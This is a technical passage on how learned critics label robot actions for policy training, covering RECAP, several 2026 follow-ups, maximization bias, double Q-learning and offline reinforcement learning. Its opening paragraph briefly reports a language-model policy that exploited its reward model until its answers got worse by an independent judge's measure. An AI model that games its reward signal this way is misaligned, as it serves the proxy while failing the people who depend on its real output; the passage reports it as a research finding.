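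The harm from a wrong label depends on its sign. If the critic wrongly accepts a light squeeze, the policy imitates a poor action that the reference policy already took. If it wrongly rejects a firm squeeze, the policy moves away from a good action, and only the KL term limits how far. In a language-model experiment where a reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels, the version that used both kinds of label learned fastest but also exploited the reward model soonest. Partway through training, its answers got worse according to GPT-4, which served as an independent judge.

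### How RECAP labels a second of motion

RECAP does not push any probability down. Its critic, the predictor of remaining steps from Amin and colleagues, is a vision-language model with 670 million parameters, smaller than the one in the policy. It takes the same camera images and instruction as the policy and predicts a distribution over 201 possible values, from immediate success down to failure. The average of that distribution serves as V. Amin and colleagues first train the critic on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and then on attempts at each task.

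The critic estimates only V, so the advantage has to come from what happened next in the recording:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(state 50 steps later) − V(current state)

Each step has a reward of −1, so the advantage measures how many steps the robot gained or lost relative to the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 330. The robot got 70 steps closer to finishing in 50 steps, so the advantage is +20. If it had fumbled and the critic still predicted 380, the advantage would be −30. At 50 commands a second, each label describes about one second of motion. During pretraining, Amin and colleagues use the rest of the episode instead of 50 steps, which is noisier but needs only one prediction from the critic.

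A threshold then turns the advantage into a label. In fine-tuning, the threshold usually labels about 40 percent of the robot's own attempts as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, it labeled only about 10 percent as positive, because good demonstrations had already produced a reliable but slow policy, and a strict threshold labels only the fastest stretches as positive. "Positive" therefore means better than a chosen share of the data for the task, so an action with a small positive advantage can still get a negative label.

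Some labels do not come from the critic. When a human operator takes over to correct the robot, RECAP marks every action in the correction as positive, on the assumption that experts always correct well. The robot's own actions before and after the takeover keep their critic labels. Amin and colleagues admit that even experts cannot guarantee consistent corrections, and that an intervention disrupts the task and does little for subtle qualities such as speed. They also mark all task demonstrations as positive in the first round of fine-tuning, which worked slightly better than using the critic.

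### A label as an input

The policy receives the label as text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", placed between the instruction and the action. It learns by ordinary imitation of every recorded action, good or bad, with that action's label in the input. At deployment the label is always "Advantage: positive".

Bayes' rule shows what this should achieve. If the policy learns the data perfectly, then

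π(a|s, positive) = π_ref(a|s) · p(positive|s,a) / p(positive|s)

where π_ref is the behavior policy. This is the distribution q from the first step of PMPO. In principle, then, a policy with the positive label does the same as a policy that imitates only the positive actions. The negative actions can help in practice because both labels share one network, which learns from them how to see the scene and move the arms.

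In DPO and PMPO, a negative label lowers an action's probability, and the freed probability may go to actions that nobody has tried. RECAP instead gives the label to the policy as an input, and the policy learns to reproduce the action when that input is "negative", so every update moves the policy towards something that a person or robot did.

This limits the damage from wrong labels but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of firm and light squeezes, and only the firm ones deserve a positive label. With perfect labels, the conditioned policy always squeezes firmly. If a random 10 percent of the labels are wrong, it squeezes firmly 90 percent of the time. If the critic labels every squeeze positive, the policy simply imitates the operators and squeezes firmly half the time. If the critic gets every label backwards, the policy always squeezes lightly, which is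 no worse than the worst behavior in the recordings.

An optional setting called classifier-free guidance gives up some of this protection. Amin and colleagues leave out the label in 30 percent of training examples, so the same network also learns to act without one. At deployment, they can exaggerate the difference between acting with the positive label and acting without it. In the example with 10 percent wrong labels, a guidance weight of 2 would raise the share of firm squeezes from 90 to 98.8 percent. But if 60 percent of the labels were wrong, it would lower that share from 40 to 31 percent. High weights can also push the robot to the edge of the movements it has learned and make its motions too aggressive, so Amin and colleagues rely mainly on the threshold and keep the weight between 1.5 and 2.5 when they use guidance.

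### RECAP on laundry, coffee and boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput, the number of successful completions per hour. The results below compare the final policy with the one that learned the task only from demonstrations.

| Task | Time limit | New attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 in each of two rounds, no corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% |
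| Eleven kinds of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 s | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Double espresso | 200 s | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures about halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 s | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, after a drop in the first round |

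Success exceeded 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry, and the robot once made espresso for 13 hours straight. Another test started with a shirt laid out so that the earlier policy often folded it with the collar facing down. After two rounds, the new policy folded it correctly 97 percent of the time. The paper's main text credits this to reinforcement learning without any human interventions, but its appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so it is unclear how much the critic's labels contributed.

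The gains in the table reflect the combined effect of new data, human corrections and critic labels. To isolate the effect of how the policy uses the labels, Amin and colleagues trained two alternatives on the final policy's data for T-shirts and shorts, one with weighted regression and the other with a version of PPO, a common policy-gradient method. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and hardly improved on the starting policy. Weighted regression succeeded fairly often but worked slowly. Amin and colleagues did not compare RECAP with a preference loss, or with simply imitating the positive actions, which Bayes' rule suggests should perform almost as well as RECAP.

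### From noisy values to wrong labels

The advantage is a small difference between two large predictions. If the critic is 15 steps too optimistic about the current state and 15 steps too pessimistic about the later one, an advantage of +20 becomes −10. With a threshold of zero, the label changes from good to bad.

*ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the subtraction by training a classifier on pairs of frames from ordinary demonstrations, without using values. The label is positive if the second frame comes more than 30 frames after the first, and negative if it comes earlier or only slightly later. To label a new recording, the classifier compares each frame with the one 50 frames earlier. If the robot has dropped a bowl and is starting again, the two frames look too close in progress, and the classifier should return a negative label.

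They checked the labels against recordings with deliberately inserted retries and failures, in which annotators had marked when each mistake began. On a bowl-stacking task, RECAP-style thresholding gave a positive label to 71 percent of the good frames, and the classifier to 79 percent. On a key-hanging task, the figures were 86 and 89 percent. Positive labels from either method were correct about 98 percent of the time for bowls and 91 percent for keys. Bad frames are rare in these recordings, though, so these last percentages could be high even if many of the bad frames were labeled positive.

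The choice of threshold, as well as noise, may contribute to the gap. Wang and colleagues set the threshold for their RECAP-style baseline to label 30 percent of frames negative, while their own classifier rejected only 4 to 6 percent of the training frames. In mostly good recordings, rejecting 30 percent of frames discards many useful actions even if the critic ranks them perfectly.

Wang and colleagues also found that a correct label can have too little effect. A label given as text has to pass through the whole language model before it reaches the part of the policy that generates actions, so they feed it directly into every layer of that part instead. Over 30 attempts per method, the RECAP-style baseline stacked the bowls in 50 percent of attempts. The new classifier raised this to 70 percent, and adding the direct input raised it to 90. On key hanging, the rates were 27, 40 and 57 percent.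 The uncertainty is large because there were so few attempts. For key hanging, the 95 percent interval is 14 to 44 percent for the baseline and 39 to 73 percent for the final policy.

A third task, opening a wardrobe door, included the comparison missing from RECAP's experiments. Plain imitation of all the recordings succeeded in 34 percent of 50 attempts. Discarding the 5.7 percent of frames that the classifier labeled negative and imitating the rest raised this to 76 percent. Training on all the frames with the label as an input reached 86 percent, and successful attempts took 43 seconds on average instead of 50. Most of the improvement in the success rate therefore came from identifying a small number of bad frames, and the extra 10 points from conditioning on the label amount to only five attempts.

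Using the threshold's labels with the direct input gave 64 percent, less than using the better classifier to discard frames. For this task, label quality mattered more than how the policy received the labels.

The classifier still measures progress in time, which is only a proxy for quality. Qing, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested a similar signal more directly in *PF-RL*. Their critic estimates the remaining work from the distance, in a learned space, between the current image and an image of the finished task. They hand-labeled 120 segments from four real-robot tasks as progress, stagnation or regression. In every task, the median advantage was highest for progress and lowest for regression.

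But some segments that people had marked as progress had advantages near zero or below. Like RECAP's advantage, this one subtracts the expected progress, so a slow but useful movement can have a negative advantage, and a threshold at zero would label it bad. PF-RL instead uses exponential weights in its offline training. With its real-robot setting, an action with an advantage of −0.3 still gets 82 percent of the weight of an action with an advantage of zero. Weights treat borderline actions less harshly than labels do, although weighted regression did poorly in RECAP's own comparison. The hand-marked segments show that the advantages are ordered correctly on average, but they don't give an error rate for labels on individual actions.

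### A reward that distinguishes a good grip from a bad one

Even an accurate value function can miss differences that its reward barely reflects. O'Mahoney and Havoutis (2026), in *DistAL*, point out that with RECAP's fixed penalty per step, a secure grasp and one that barely holds the object can have the same value despite very different chances of success. The penalty for failure does carry some of this information back to the moment of the grasp, but noisily.

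The method replaces the fixed penalty with one based on how unfamiliar the scene looks. For each camera image, it finds the ten most similar images in the policy's training data, comparing features from the policy's own vision encoder, and uses the average distance to them as the penalty. The idea is that the training data shows the task going well, so a robot in an unfamiliar scene has probably made a mistake. The separate, large penalty for failure stays, so that the critic doesn't favor a robot that sits still in a familiar position.

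On two tasks with a two-armed robot, they compared this reward with RECAP's, using the same 50 practice attempts per task. For unplugging an ethernet cable, the success rate was 46 percent with the original policy, 72 percent with RECAP's reward and 87 percent with the new one. For pulling the lid off a pen, the rates were 42, 48 and 52 percent, and the last two are too close to show which reward is better. A cable left in its socket is easy to see, but the pen failures were mostly grasps that looked correct and then slipped, and the distance predicted them barely better than chance on individual frames. The firm and light squeezes in the ball example would raise the same problem, since they look nearly identical to a camera.

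In simulation, the average success rates were 75.1 percent for the original policy, 77.2 with RECAP's reward and 78.4 with the distance. The difference between the two rewards is small compared with the variation between training runs. In some conditions, either reward lowered success, from 77.8 to 64.0 percent when the experimenters changed the layout of the objects and from 76.6 to about 65 percent when they reworded the instructions. O'Mahoney and Havoutis suspect that these changes alter the correct behavior but leave the scene looking familiar, so neither critic detects a failure until late.

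O'Mahoney and Havoutis also set the threshold so that 30 percent of actions were labeled positive, whereas Wang and colleagues labeled 70 percent positive, though both groups followed the 30 percent rule for pretraining in Amin and colleagues' paper. The paper supports both readings. Its main text puts the threshold at the 30th percentile, which would leave 70 percent of actions above it, but in its appendix, about 30 percent of the data is positive. The "RECAP-style" baselines in these studies are therefore different methods.

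### Only what the robot has done

RECAP labels only actions that an operator or robot has executed. If neither has ever squeezed the ball from the side, that action can't be labeled good, however well it would work. New behavior has to come from randomness in the policy or from human corrections, and Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy.

A policy's own attempts can become less varied during training. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) tracked a simulated robot policy as it trained with GRPO, a method that compares the outcomes of a group of attempts and uses no critic. The attempts became steadily more alike, and the success rate leveled off early. When Kong and colleagues collected 1,024 attempts per update and kept only the 512 most varied, the policy learned as well as with all 1,024, and much better than with 512 ordinary ones. A policy that learns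 only from its own attempts therefore depends heavily on how varied they are. RECAP's operators add some variety through their corrections, but they made none for T-shirts and shorts, because the policy was already almost as fast as they were.

The same restriction protects RECAP from many of its critic's errors. The value function scores only situations that the robot reached, and each advantage includes what happened over the following second. PAO-DP lacks this protection, because picking the top-scored of several new candidates favors any action that the critic overrates. PMPO with the Control Suite's four proposed actions has the same weakness. The squeeze from the side might score highest in such a comparison, even though no recording shows whether the ball would stay in the gripper.

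## Why critics overestimate, and when an error reverses a label

Suppose a critic scores ten ways of squeezing the ball, all with a true Q-value of 0.72. Some scores are slightly high and others slightly low, but the errors average zero, so each score on its own is unbiased. The highest of the ten scores is biased upward because the top-scoring squeeze usually has a positive error. This effect, called maximization bias, inflates a critic's scores during training and occurs again when the critic selects an action for a preference pair.

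### The highest of several noisy scores

If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the highest score exceeds the shared true value by an average of 1.03σ for four actions, 1.54σ for ten and 1.77σ for sixteen. With σ = 0.1, the top-scored of the ten squeezes scores 0.87 on average.

*Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) relates this overestimation to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

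Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, described the problem when many researchers had seen value learning with neural networks fail and didn't know why. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, which makes the highest score among n equally good actions too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) on average, or 0.82ε for ten actions. Equally good actions are the worst case. If the best action is better than the others by more than 2ε, it always gets the highest score and there is no bias. They expected a large bias in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally good, and a small one in games, which often have few good moves. Robot motor commands are closer to navigation, since turning the wrist one degree further rarely affects whether the ball stays in the gripper.

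### How the excess moves back through time

Thrun and Schwartz studied Q-learning, a bootstrapping method whose target is the reward plus γ times the highest score in the next state. Each target therefore includes the next state's excess, and the state before it inherits that excess and adds its own. If a reward of 1 lies m steps ahead and all actions are equally good at every step, the learned value is

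γ^m + c · (γ + γ² + … + γ^m), where c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

The first term is the correct value and the rest is the accumulated excess. With five actions, ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, the learned value ten steps from the goal is 1.22, while the correct value is 0.90. A hundred steps away, the learned value is 2.46 and the correct value is 0.37. Both learned values are above 1, which no return in this task can exceed, and the critic rates the more distant state higher, even though each new error is at most 0.05. Thrun and Schwartz show that this reversal occurs whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is 0.968 here.

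They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. With the function approximator that worked best, learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. One of the less successful neural networks often overestimated values by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

Van Hasselt demonstrated the same effect with roulette. The simulated player can place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or stop playing and receive nothing. With γ = 0.95 and a common learning-rate schedule, Q-learning's value estimates for every bet were still more than $22 after 100,000 rounds of updates. A different schedule reduced the estimates to about $9.60, still far too high.

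In robotics, the critic usually can't compare every possible action because motor commands are continuous, but training the policy to choose high-scoring actions has a similar effect to taking the maximum. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) that a small policy update along the critic's gradient leads to overestimation, provided the critic doesn't already underestimate the value of the policy that the true values would have produced. They then measured the overestimation on two simulated walking robots by comparing the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 episodes under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high.

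Fujimoto and colleagues also show that small errors add up even when the targets don't take a maximum over actions. A bootstrapped critic never matches its targets exactly, and its value for an action includes the discounted sum of all the mismatches that follow. If the critic is 0.001 above its target at every step and γ = 0.99, the total error approaches 0.1.

### Using two critics

Van Hasselt's remedy, double Q-learning, trains two critics on separate experience. One critic picks the action it rates highest in the next state, and the other provides that action's value for the target. If their errors are independent, the second critic is not especially likely to overestimate the action that the first one picked. On roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than standard Q-learning.

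The method can instead underestimate the value of the best action. When the first critic picks a worse action, the second critic's score is on average that worse action's true value.

In practice, the two critics' errors are rarely independent. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the first critic picks among ten equally good actions, the second critic still overrates the chosen action by 0.77σ on average. Double DQN, a popular adaptation for deep networks, trains only one critic and uses an older copy of it as the second. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that this leaves the two estimates correlated and the values too high. It also found that training two value functions instead reduced overestimation and improved scores on 47 of 57 Atari games.

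Fujimoto and colleagues found that even two separately trained critics overestimated, partly because they learned from the same recorded experience and from each other's estimates. They therefore used the lower of the two scores in the target:

target = r + γ · min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) )

Clipped double Q-learning, part of the widely used algorithm TD3, uses the lower of two critics' scores. For ten equally good actions and independent errors with standard deviation σ, Q₁ overestimates the action it ranks highest by an average of 1.54σ, while Q₂ has no average error on that action. The lower of the two scores averages 0.05σ below the true value, so the bias nearly disappears. But if the action is chosen independently of the critics' scores, the lower score averages 0.56σ below the true value.

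Fujimoto and colleagues argue that underestimation does less damage than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and those errors don't spread through later updates. TD3 uses the minimum of its two critics' estimates. Removing that step cut its average return from 4,185 to 850 on a simulated four-legged robot, from 3,305 to 1,837 on a second walker, and from 4,565 to 2,579 on a third. On the fourth task, a running robot, the return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

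Critics can also underestimate. *Optimistic critics can empower small actors* (2025) reports that critics gave lower values when trained alongside smaller policy networks than alongside normal-sized ones. It attributes the small policies' poor results largely to underestimation and a lack of variety in their actions.

The argument that underestimation is safer is weaker for preference pairs. If a critic underrates the operator's recorded action enough to score it below the alternative, the recorded action becomes the rejected one and the preference loss makes it less likely. Underrating the recorded action by 0.2 has the same effect on the label as overrating the alternative by 0.2.

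### Which errors change a label

A critic can badly misjudge values and still rank actions correctly. In a small maze with very noisy rewards, van Hasselt found that double Q-learning collected much more reward than ordinary Q-learning, although its value estimates were about as inaccurate.

If the critic makes the same error for every action in a state, the error cancels in the difference between two actions' scores. If poor lighting makes the critic overrate every squeeze by 0.3, the firm squeeze still scores 0.36 higher than the light one. But RECAP's advantage subtracts the value of one state from the value of another, so an error in one of them remains.

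The roulette experiment shows both cases. Every bet returns the player to the same table, so all the bets share the same inflated future value. By the end, their scores ranged only from $22.63 to $22.67. Each score was more than $22 too high, but nearly all of that error cancels when the critic compares two bets. The error remains when it compares a bet with walking away, which ends the game and so has no future value to inflate. A critic label for that pair would always favor the bet, even though betting loses money on average.

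The remaining errors differ between actions. Suppose one action is truly better by Δ and each score has an independent bell-curve error with standard deviation σ. The difference between the two errors then has a standard deviation of σ√2, so the probability of a reversed label is

P(reversal) = Φ( −Δ / (σ√2) )

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x. This gives 24 percent when Δ equals σ and 47 percent when Δ is a tenth of σ. With σ = 0.2, the critic would rank the firm and light squeezes in the wrong order 10 percent of the time. For two firm squeezes that differ in value by 0.001, the figure is 49.9 percent, so the label is essentially a coin flip.

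Errors that are partly shared between two actions reverse fewer labels. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the chance of reversal at Δ = σ drops from 24 to about 1 percent. To judge a critic's labels, we therefore need to know how its errors differ between actions in the same state, which its average error doesn't measure.

Differences between action values are often tiny compared with the values themselves. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that in the Atari game Seaquest, a trained critic's values for the top two actions differed by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15. If the true gap were also 0.04, independent errors of 1 percent of the state value would reverse the order of the two actions 43 percent of the time.

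Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, measured reversals directly. Their agent is a language model that does household tasks, such as cleaning a plate and putting it in a cabinet, in a text-based simulator, and their critic estimates the probability of success. At randomly chosen points, they tried each of the agent's candidate actions in a copy of the simulator and ran three continuations from each result. They then checked the critic's ranking on the 195 pairs of actions whose success rates differed.

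The critic ranked only 57 percent of the pairs correctly. Its accuracy was 53 percent on the half of the pairs with the smaller score gaps, and 71 percent on the quarter with the largest. In 12 pairs, one action succeeded in all three continuations and the other in none, and the critic ranked 11 of those correctly. With only three continuations per action, some of the measured differences must be due to luck, so the critic's real accuracy is probably higher than 57 percent.

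Such a critic can still be useful. When the agent chose whichever of four candidate actions led to the state the critic scored highest, it completed 70.4 percent of tasks, compared with 56.9 percent when it took a majority vote among the candidates. Gao and colleagues also trained the agent on labels that marked the critic's favorite of the four, using a model to predict each action's outcome. This training raised the agent's success rate without the critic from 57.1 to 65.3 percent, whereas training on labels from the majority vote left it unchanged. A likely explanation is that most of the critic's mistakes concern pairs of actions where the choice matters little.

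*RankQ* (Choi and Xu, 2026) found a similar pattern on a simulated cube-stacking task. It tested whether critics scored actions from successful attempts above altered versions of those actions. A critic trained only by bootstrapping had the lowest accuracy. Two others, trained to give unfamiliar actions low scores, were accurate when the alternatives were random or heavily altered, but less so when they were slightly altered. Choi and Xu assume that the altered versions are worse, which may not hold for every small change. PAO-DP's critic mostly has to compare actions that differ only slightly, because the candidates imitate the recorded actions.

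### Ten candidates against one recorded action

The reversal formula applies to two actions chosen without regard to their scores, but PAO-DP compares the recorded action with the best-scored of ten candidates. PAO-DP avoids one source of maximization bias by training its critic without searching over unrecorded actions, but selecting the best-scored candidate reintroduces this bias.

Suppose the recorded action and the ten candidates are all equally good, and the critic's scores for them have independent, equally noisy errors. The recorded action will still score below the highest-scoring candidate ten times in eleven, so the preference loss will usually push the policy away from the operator's action even though no candidate is better.

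If the recorded action is truly better by 1σ, a single randomly chosen candidate with the same amount of noise would outscore it 24 percent of the time, but the best-scored of ten would outscore it 68 percent of the time. The critic has trained on the recorded action, so its score there may be more accurate. This makes a reversed label more likely, because the recorded action has less chance of being overestimated itself. If the critic scores the recorded action exactly, the action loses whenever any of the ten candidates has an error above 1σ, which happens with probability 1 − Φ(1)¹⁰, or 82 percent.

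| True lead of the recorded action | Loses to one random candidate | Loses to the best-scored of ten | Loses to the best-scored of ten if its own score is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1σ | 24% | 68% | 82% |
| 2σ | 8% | 34% | 21% |
| 3σ | 2% | 10% | 1% |

The label smoothing that Zhang and colleagues use assumes that every label is equally likely to be reversed, with a probability below one half. For these pairs, the probability depends heavily on the true gap and can exceed one half. Where it does, reversing all the labels would make them more accurate.

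The example is deliberately unfavorable, because the candidates have nothing to offer over one another. If their true values also vary, with standard deviation τ, a high score is partly deserved. The best-scored of ten then has a true value above the candidates' average by

1.54 · τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

and its score is too high by the same expression with σ² in place of τ² in the numerator. When τ equals σ, the selected candidate is truly better than average by 1.09σ and overrated by another 1.09σ. When τ is a tenth of σ, the real gain is only 0.015σ and the excess is 1.53σ. So generating more candidates helps when they differ in quality by more than the critic's error, and mostly collects errors when they don't.

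PAO-DP uses the same critic to choose the candidate and to compare it with the recorded action. Using a second critic with independent errors for the comparison, an idea taken from double Q-learning, would also help. A recorded action that is better by 1σ would then lose the comparison 24 percent of the time instead of 68 percent, or 16 percent instead of 82 percent if its own score is exact.

*CARE-VI* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing a candidate from scoring it when constructing bootstrapping targets. Two critics rank the candidates and a third scores the chosen one. The method then uses either the third critic's score or the average of the other two critics' scores, whichever is lower. It also keeps several candidates when the leader's margin is small compared with the critics' disagreement. With ten candidates and a 5 percent failure probability, the formula requires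 a lead of about seven times the assumed minimum noise, even if the critics agree exactly. Zou and colleagues added the method to three standard algorithms on four simulated tasks, and it had the highest average return in all twelve combinations. However, they tested it on targets, not on preference labels. They also point out that disagreement between critics cannot reveal an error that the critics share.

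### Are labels safer than exponential weights?

The ball example supports Zhang and colleagues' objection that errors in the Q-values distort the weights in weighted regression. With correct scores and η = 0.1, the policy squeezes firmly 97 percent of the time. If the critic overrates the light squeeze by 0.30, scoring it 0.66, the firm squeeze's weight drops from 36.6 times the light squeeze's weight to 1.8 times, and the policy squeezes firmly 65 percent of the time. The preference label stays the same because the firm squeeze still scores higher.

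Random errors also make the weights uneven. With σ = 0.2 and η = 0.1, a batch of 256 equally good recorded actions would carry about as much information as five equally weighted ones. Many implementations cap the weights to limit this. An error's effect on a label is already limited, because overrating an action by 5 produces the same label as overrating it by 0.5 if either is enough to win the comparison.

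But the advantage disappears once the error exceeds the gap. If the critic overrates the light squeeze by 0.40, the light squeeze scores 0.76 and wins the comparison. A policy trained with weighted regression would still squeeze firmly 40 percent of the time, because the scores are close. The label, however, is wrong, and if the critic repeats the error, the DPO loss keeps pushing the policy towards the light squeeze. Although labels are safer against large errors that leave the order intact, weights are therefore safer when a small error reverses a close comparison.

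Neither property addresses selection. Weighted regression in its usual form learns only from recorded actions, which the critic had no part in choosing. In PAO-DP, an overrated candidate enters the pair only if it scores highest of ten, so the critic's errors influence which actions the policy learns from. The label limits how strongly each such candidate can influence the policy, but not how often they win. The effects of random errors partly cancel across states, but if the critic overrates hard squeezes everywhere, the labels all push the policy in the same direction.

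Zhang and colleagues support their argument with an experiment on one of the Kitchen datasets. When they varied the weight of the policy-improvement term relative to plain imitation, PAO-DP's results changed little, while those of two weighted-regression methods changed considerably. PAO-DP was therefore easier to tune on that dataset, but the experiment didn't vary the critic's errors, so it doesn't show that labels tolerate them better. Chen and colleagues' comparison of labels with full Q-values is closer to a direct test. The labels fell further behind the Q-values as the number of candidates grew, which is expected if choosing the highest-scoring candidate also selects for the critic's errors.

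All these calculations assume independent errors of equal size. Thrun and Schwartz warned that errors in function approximation generally aren't independent. The errors are also unlikely to be equal in size, because a critic has less evidence about actions that differ from its training data. If one of the ten squeezes has an error with three times the standard deviation of the others, it will get the highest score much more often than one time in ten, even if it is no better than the rest.

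## Actions and policies the critic was not trained on

If every operator squeezed the ball from above, the critic still scores a squeeze from the side, because a neural network outputs a number for any input, but its training included no recordings that could correct that score. As training on the critic's labels moves the policy away from the recordings, the policy takes actions nobody recorded, follows them with different later actions, and reaches states the critic has not labeled. Each of these changes makes the labels less useful in a different way.

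### Unfamiliar actions

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term "extrapolation error" for the unrealistic values that a critic gives to actions missing from its data. The error enters through bootstrapping, in which the training target includes the critic's own estimate of the value of the policy's next action. If that action, such as a squeeze from the side, is missing from the data, the estimate is a guess, and the critic learns from it as if it were data.

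Missing data is the most obvious cause, but Fujimoto and colleagues name two others. A small sample can misrepresent the odds. If the ball stayed put in both recorded light squeezes, for example, the estimated chance of it slipping is zero. Training also weights each action by how often it appears in the recordings, so the critic can be inaccurate about a rare action that the new policy takes often.

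The experiments trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward using DDPG, a standard algorithm that trains a policy to maximize its critic's score. One agent collected the data, and another learned from that data without ever acting. In one test the data came from a million steps with a lot of random noise, and in another from a million steps by a trained expert. In a third, both agents trained at the same time, with the same algorithm, on the same growing dataset. In all three tests, the agent that never acted did much worse than the one that collected the data.

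The shared-record test is the most informative because the two agents learned from identical data and there was still a large gap between them in every trial. When the acting agent overrates an action, it tries the action, gets a lower reward than it predicted and corrects the score. The other agent can't make this correction because it doesn't try the actions it overrates. When trained on the expert's data, it soon came to prefer actions the expert had not taken, and its value estimates diverged. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports a similar failure on Atari games, where standard algorithms trained on one policy's recordings did worse than that policy.

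Collecting more of the same data doesn't solve the problem. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, trained a standard algorithm on expert recordings of a simulated running robot. The algorithm earned negative returns while its value estimates were enormous, and larger datasets did not close the gap. A standard algorithm often did well on recordings of random behavior, because random data contain every kind of action. Expert demonstrations can therefore train a worse critic than less skilled ones, since they never show what happens after a mistake.

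Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy, BCQ, trains a generative model to imitate the recorded actions, draws candidates from it, adjusts each one slightly and takes the one with the highest score. It was the only method they tested that matched or beat the data-collecting policy on every task. PAO-DP chooses the candidates for its labels in nearly the same way. With one candidate and no adjustment, BCQ is plain imitation, and with unlimited candidates and adjustments it approaches ordinary Q-learning. The number of candidates therefore affects how far the chosen action can be from the data. If the model produces a strange squeeze once in a hundred draws, that squeeze will appear in 10 percent of sets of ten candidates and 63 percent of sets of a hundred. If the critic badly overrates it, it will be chosen whenever it appears.

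Kumar and colleagues consider BCQ too strict when the data are poor. If the operators squeezed at random, a policy that has to resemble them will also squeeze at random. BEAR, the method they propose, lets the policy choose any action that the behavior policy takes with more than negligible probability. It learned well from random, mediocre and expert data, while BCQ mostly stayed close to plain imitation. BEAR did worse on mediocre data when they replaced its constraint with a KL penalty, the kind from which DPO is derived. Its performance still sometimes declined in long training runs, so it doesn't fully solve the problem.

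How much the critic has to extrapolate when it labels actions depends on where those actions come from:

| Source of the actions | Examples | What the critic has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| The recordings | RECAP, weighted regression | Actions whose consequences it has seen |
| A model that imitates the recordings | PAO-DP, BCQ | Mostly familiar actions, with some rare or distorted ones |
| The current policy | BPR | Actions that become less familiar as the policy changes |

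PAO-DP avoids the worst of DDPG's problems because its critic trains only on recorded actions. An inaccurate score for one of the ten candidates can still reverse a label, but it doesn't make the critic's other scores less accurate.

### When a different policy takes over

A label can also be wrong for the new policy even though the critic has made no error. Suppose the operators usually carry the ball jerkily, so that a firmly held ball reaches the plate 80 percent of the time and a lightly held one 40 percent. The critic then correctly scores the firm squeeze higher. A few recordings show smooth carrying, and training moves the policy towards it. With smooth carrying, the firm squeeze succeeds 85 percent of the time, because the ball sometimes sticks to the fingers. The light squeeze succeeds 95 percent of the time, so the old label now favors the worse action.

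A critic trained on the average outcomes of the recordings scores each action as if the operators will act from then on. PAO-DP's critic, trained with implicit Q-learning, is weighted towards the best recorded actions, so its scores reflect a somewhat better continuation. People may assume yet another continuation. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) model human preferences as judgments of how far each action falls short of the best possible one, assuming optimal behavior afterwards.

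Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, describe a case like the two squeezes, in which one state is better if a poor policy continues and another is better if the optimal policy does. If a dataset mixes both policies without labeling them, the learner wrongly attributes the contradiction to chance in the environment. They tested this on six simulated manipulation tasks, with preference labels from a trained critic. They compared a method that treated all behavior as if the optimal policy had produced it with their own, which took account of the policy behind each recording. On data that included policies with 20 and 50 percent success rates, the first method averaged 40 percent success and theirs averaged 66 percent when each recorded segment appeared in only one comparison. But the gap was 21 points on more uniform data, so mixing policies accounts for only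 a small part of the 26-point difference.

### One step of improvement

Labels that assume the old policy continues are still useful. Suppose that in every state the new policy chooses actions that an exact critic of the old policy rates above average. Taking one such action and then following the old policy gives a better expected result than using the old policy throughout. Taking another such action at the next step improves the expected result again, and this continues until the new policy chooses every action. The new policy is therefore at least as good as the old one from every state.

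In the example, operators who squeeze firmly half the time and lightly half the time succeed 60 percent of the time. The first round of labels favors firm squeezes and smooth carrying, which together succeed 85 percent of the time. Reaching 95 percent requires a light squeeze, and only a critic whose estimates assume smooth carrying will rate a light squeeze above a firm one. Repeated improvement therefore requires training a new critic after each round.

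Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, tested stopping training after the first round. Their critic bootstraps from the next recorded action, so it estimates the behavior policy's own Q-values, and the policy then improves once against it. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that this approach is appealing because training the critic never involves actions outside the data. The improvement step can still involve them. For example, one version of the method draws several actions from a clone of the behavior policy and takes the one with the highest score, which again relies on the critic's estimates for actions that may not be in the data.

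They compared one step with several full rounds, each with a newly trained critic, and with the usual method of alternating critic and policy updates. On data from a partly trained hopping robot, one step scored 83.3, several rounds 53.0 and alternation 54.2. One step also scored highest on data from two other partly trained robots. On random data from the running robot, it scored lowest, with 6.9 against 13.7 for several rounds and 16.3 for alternation.

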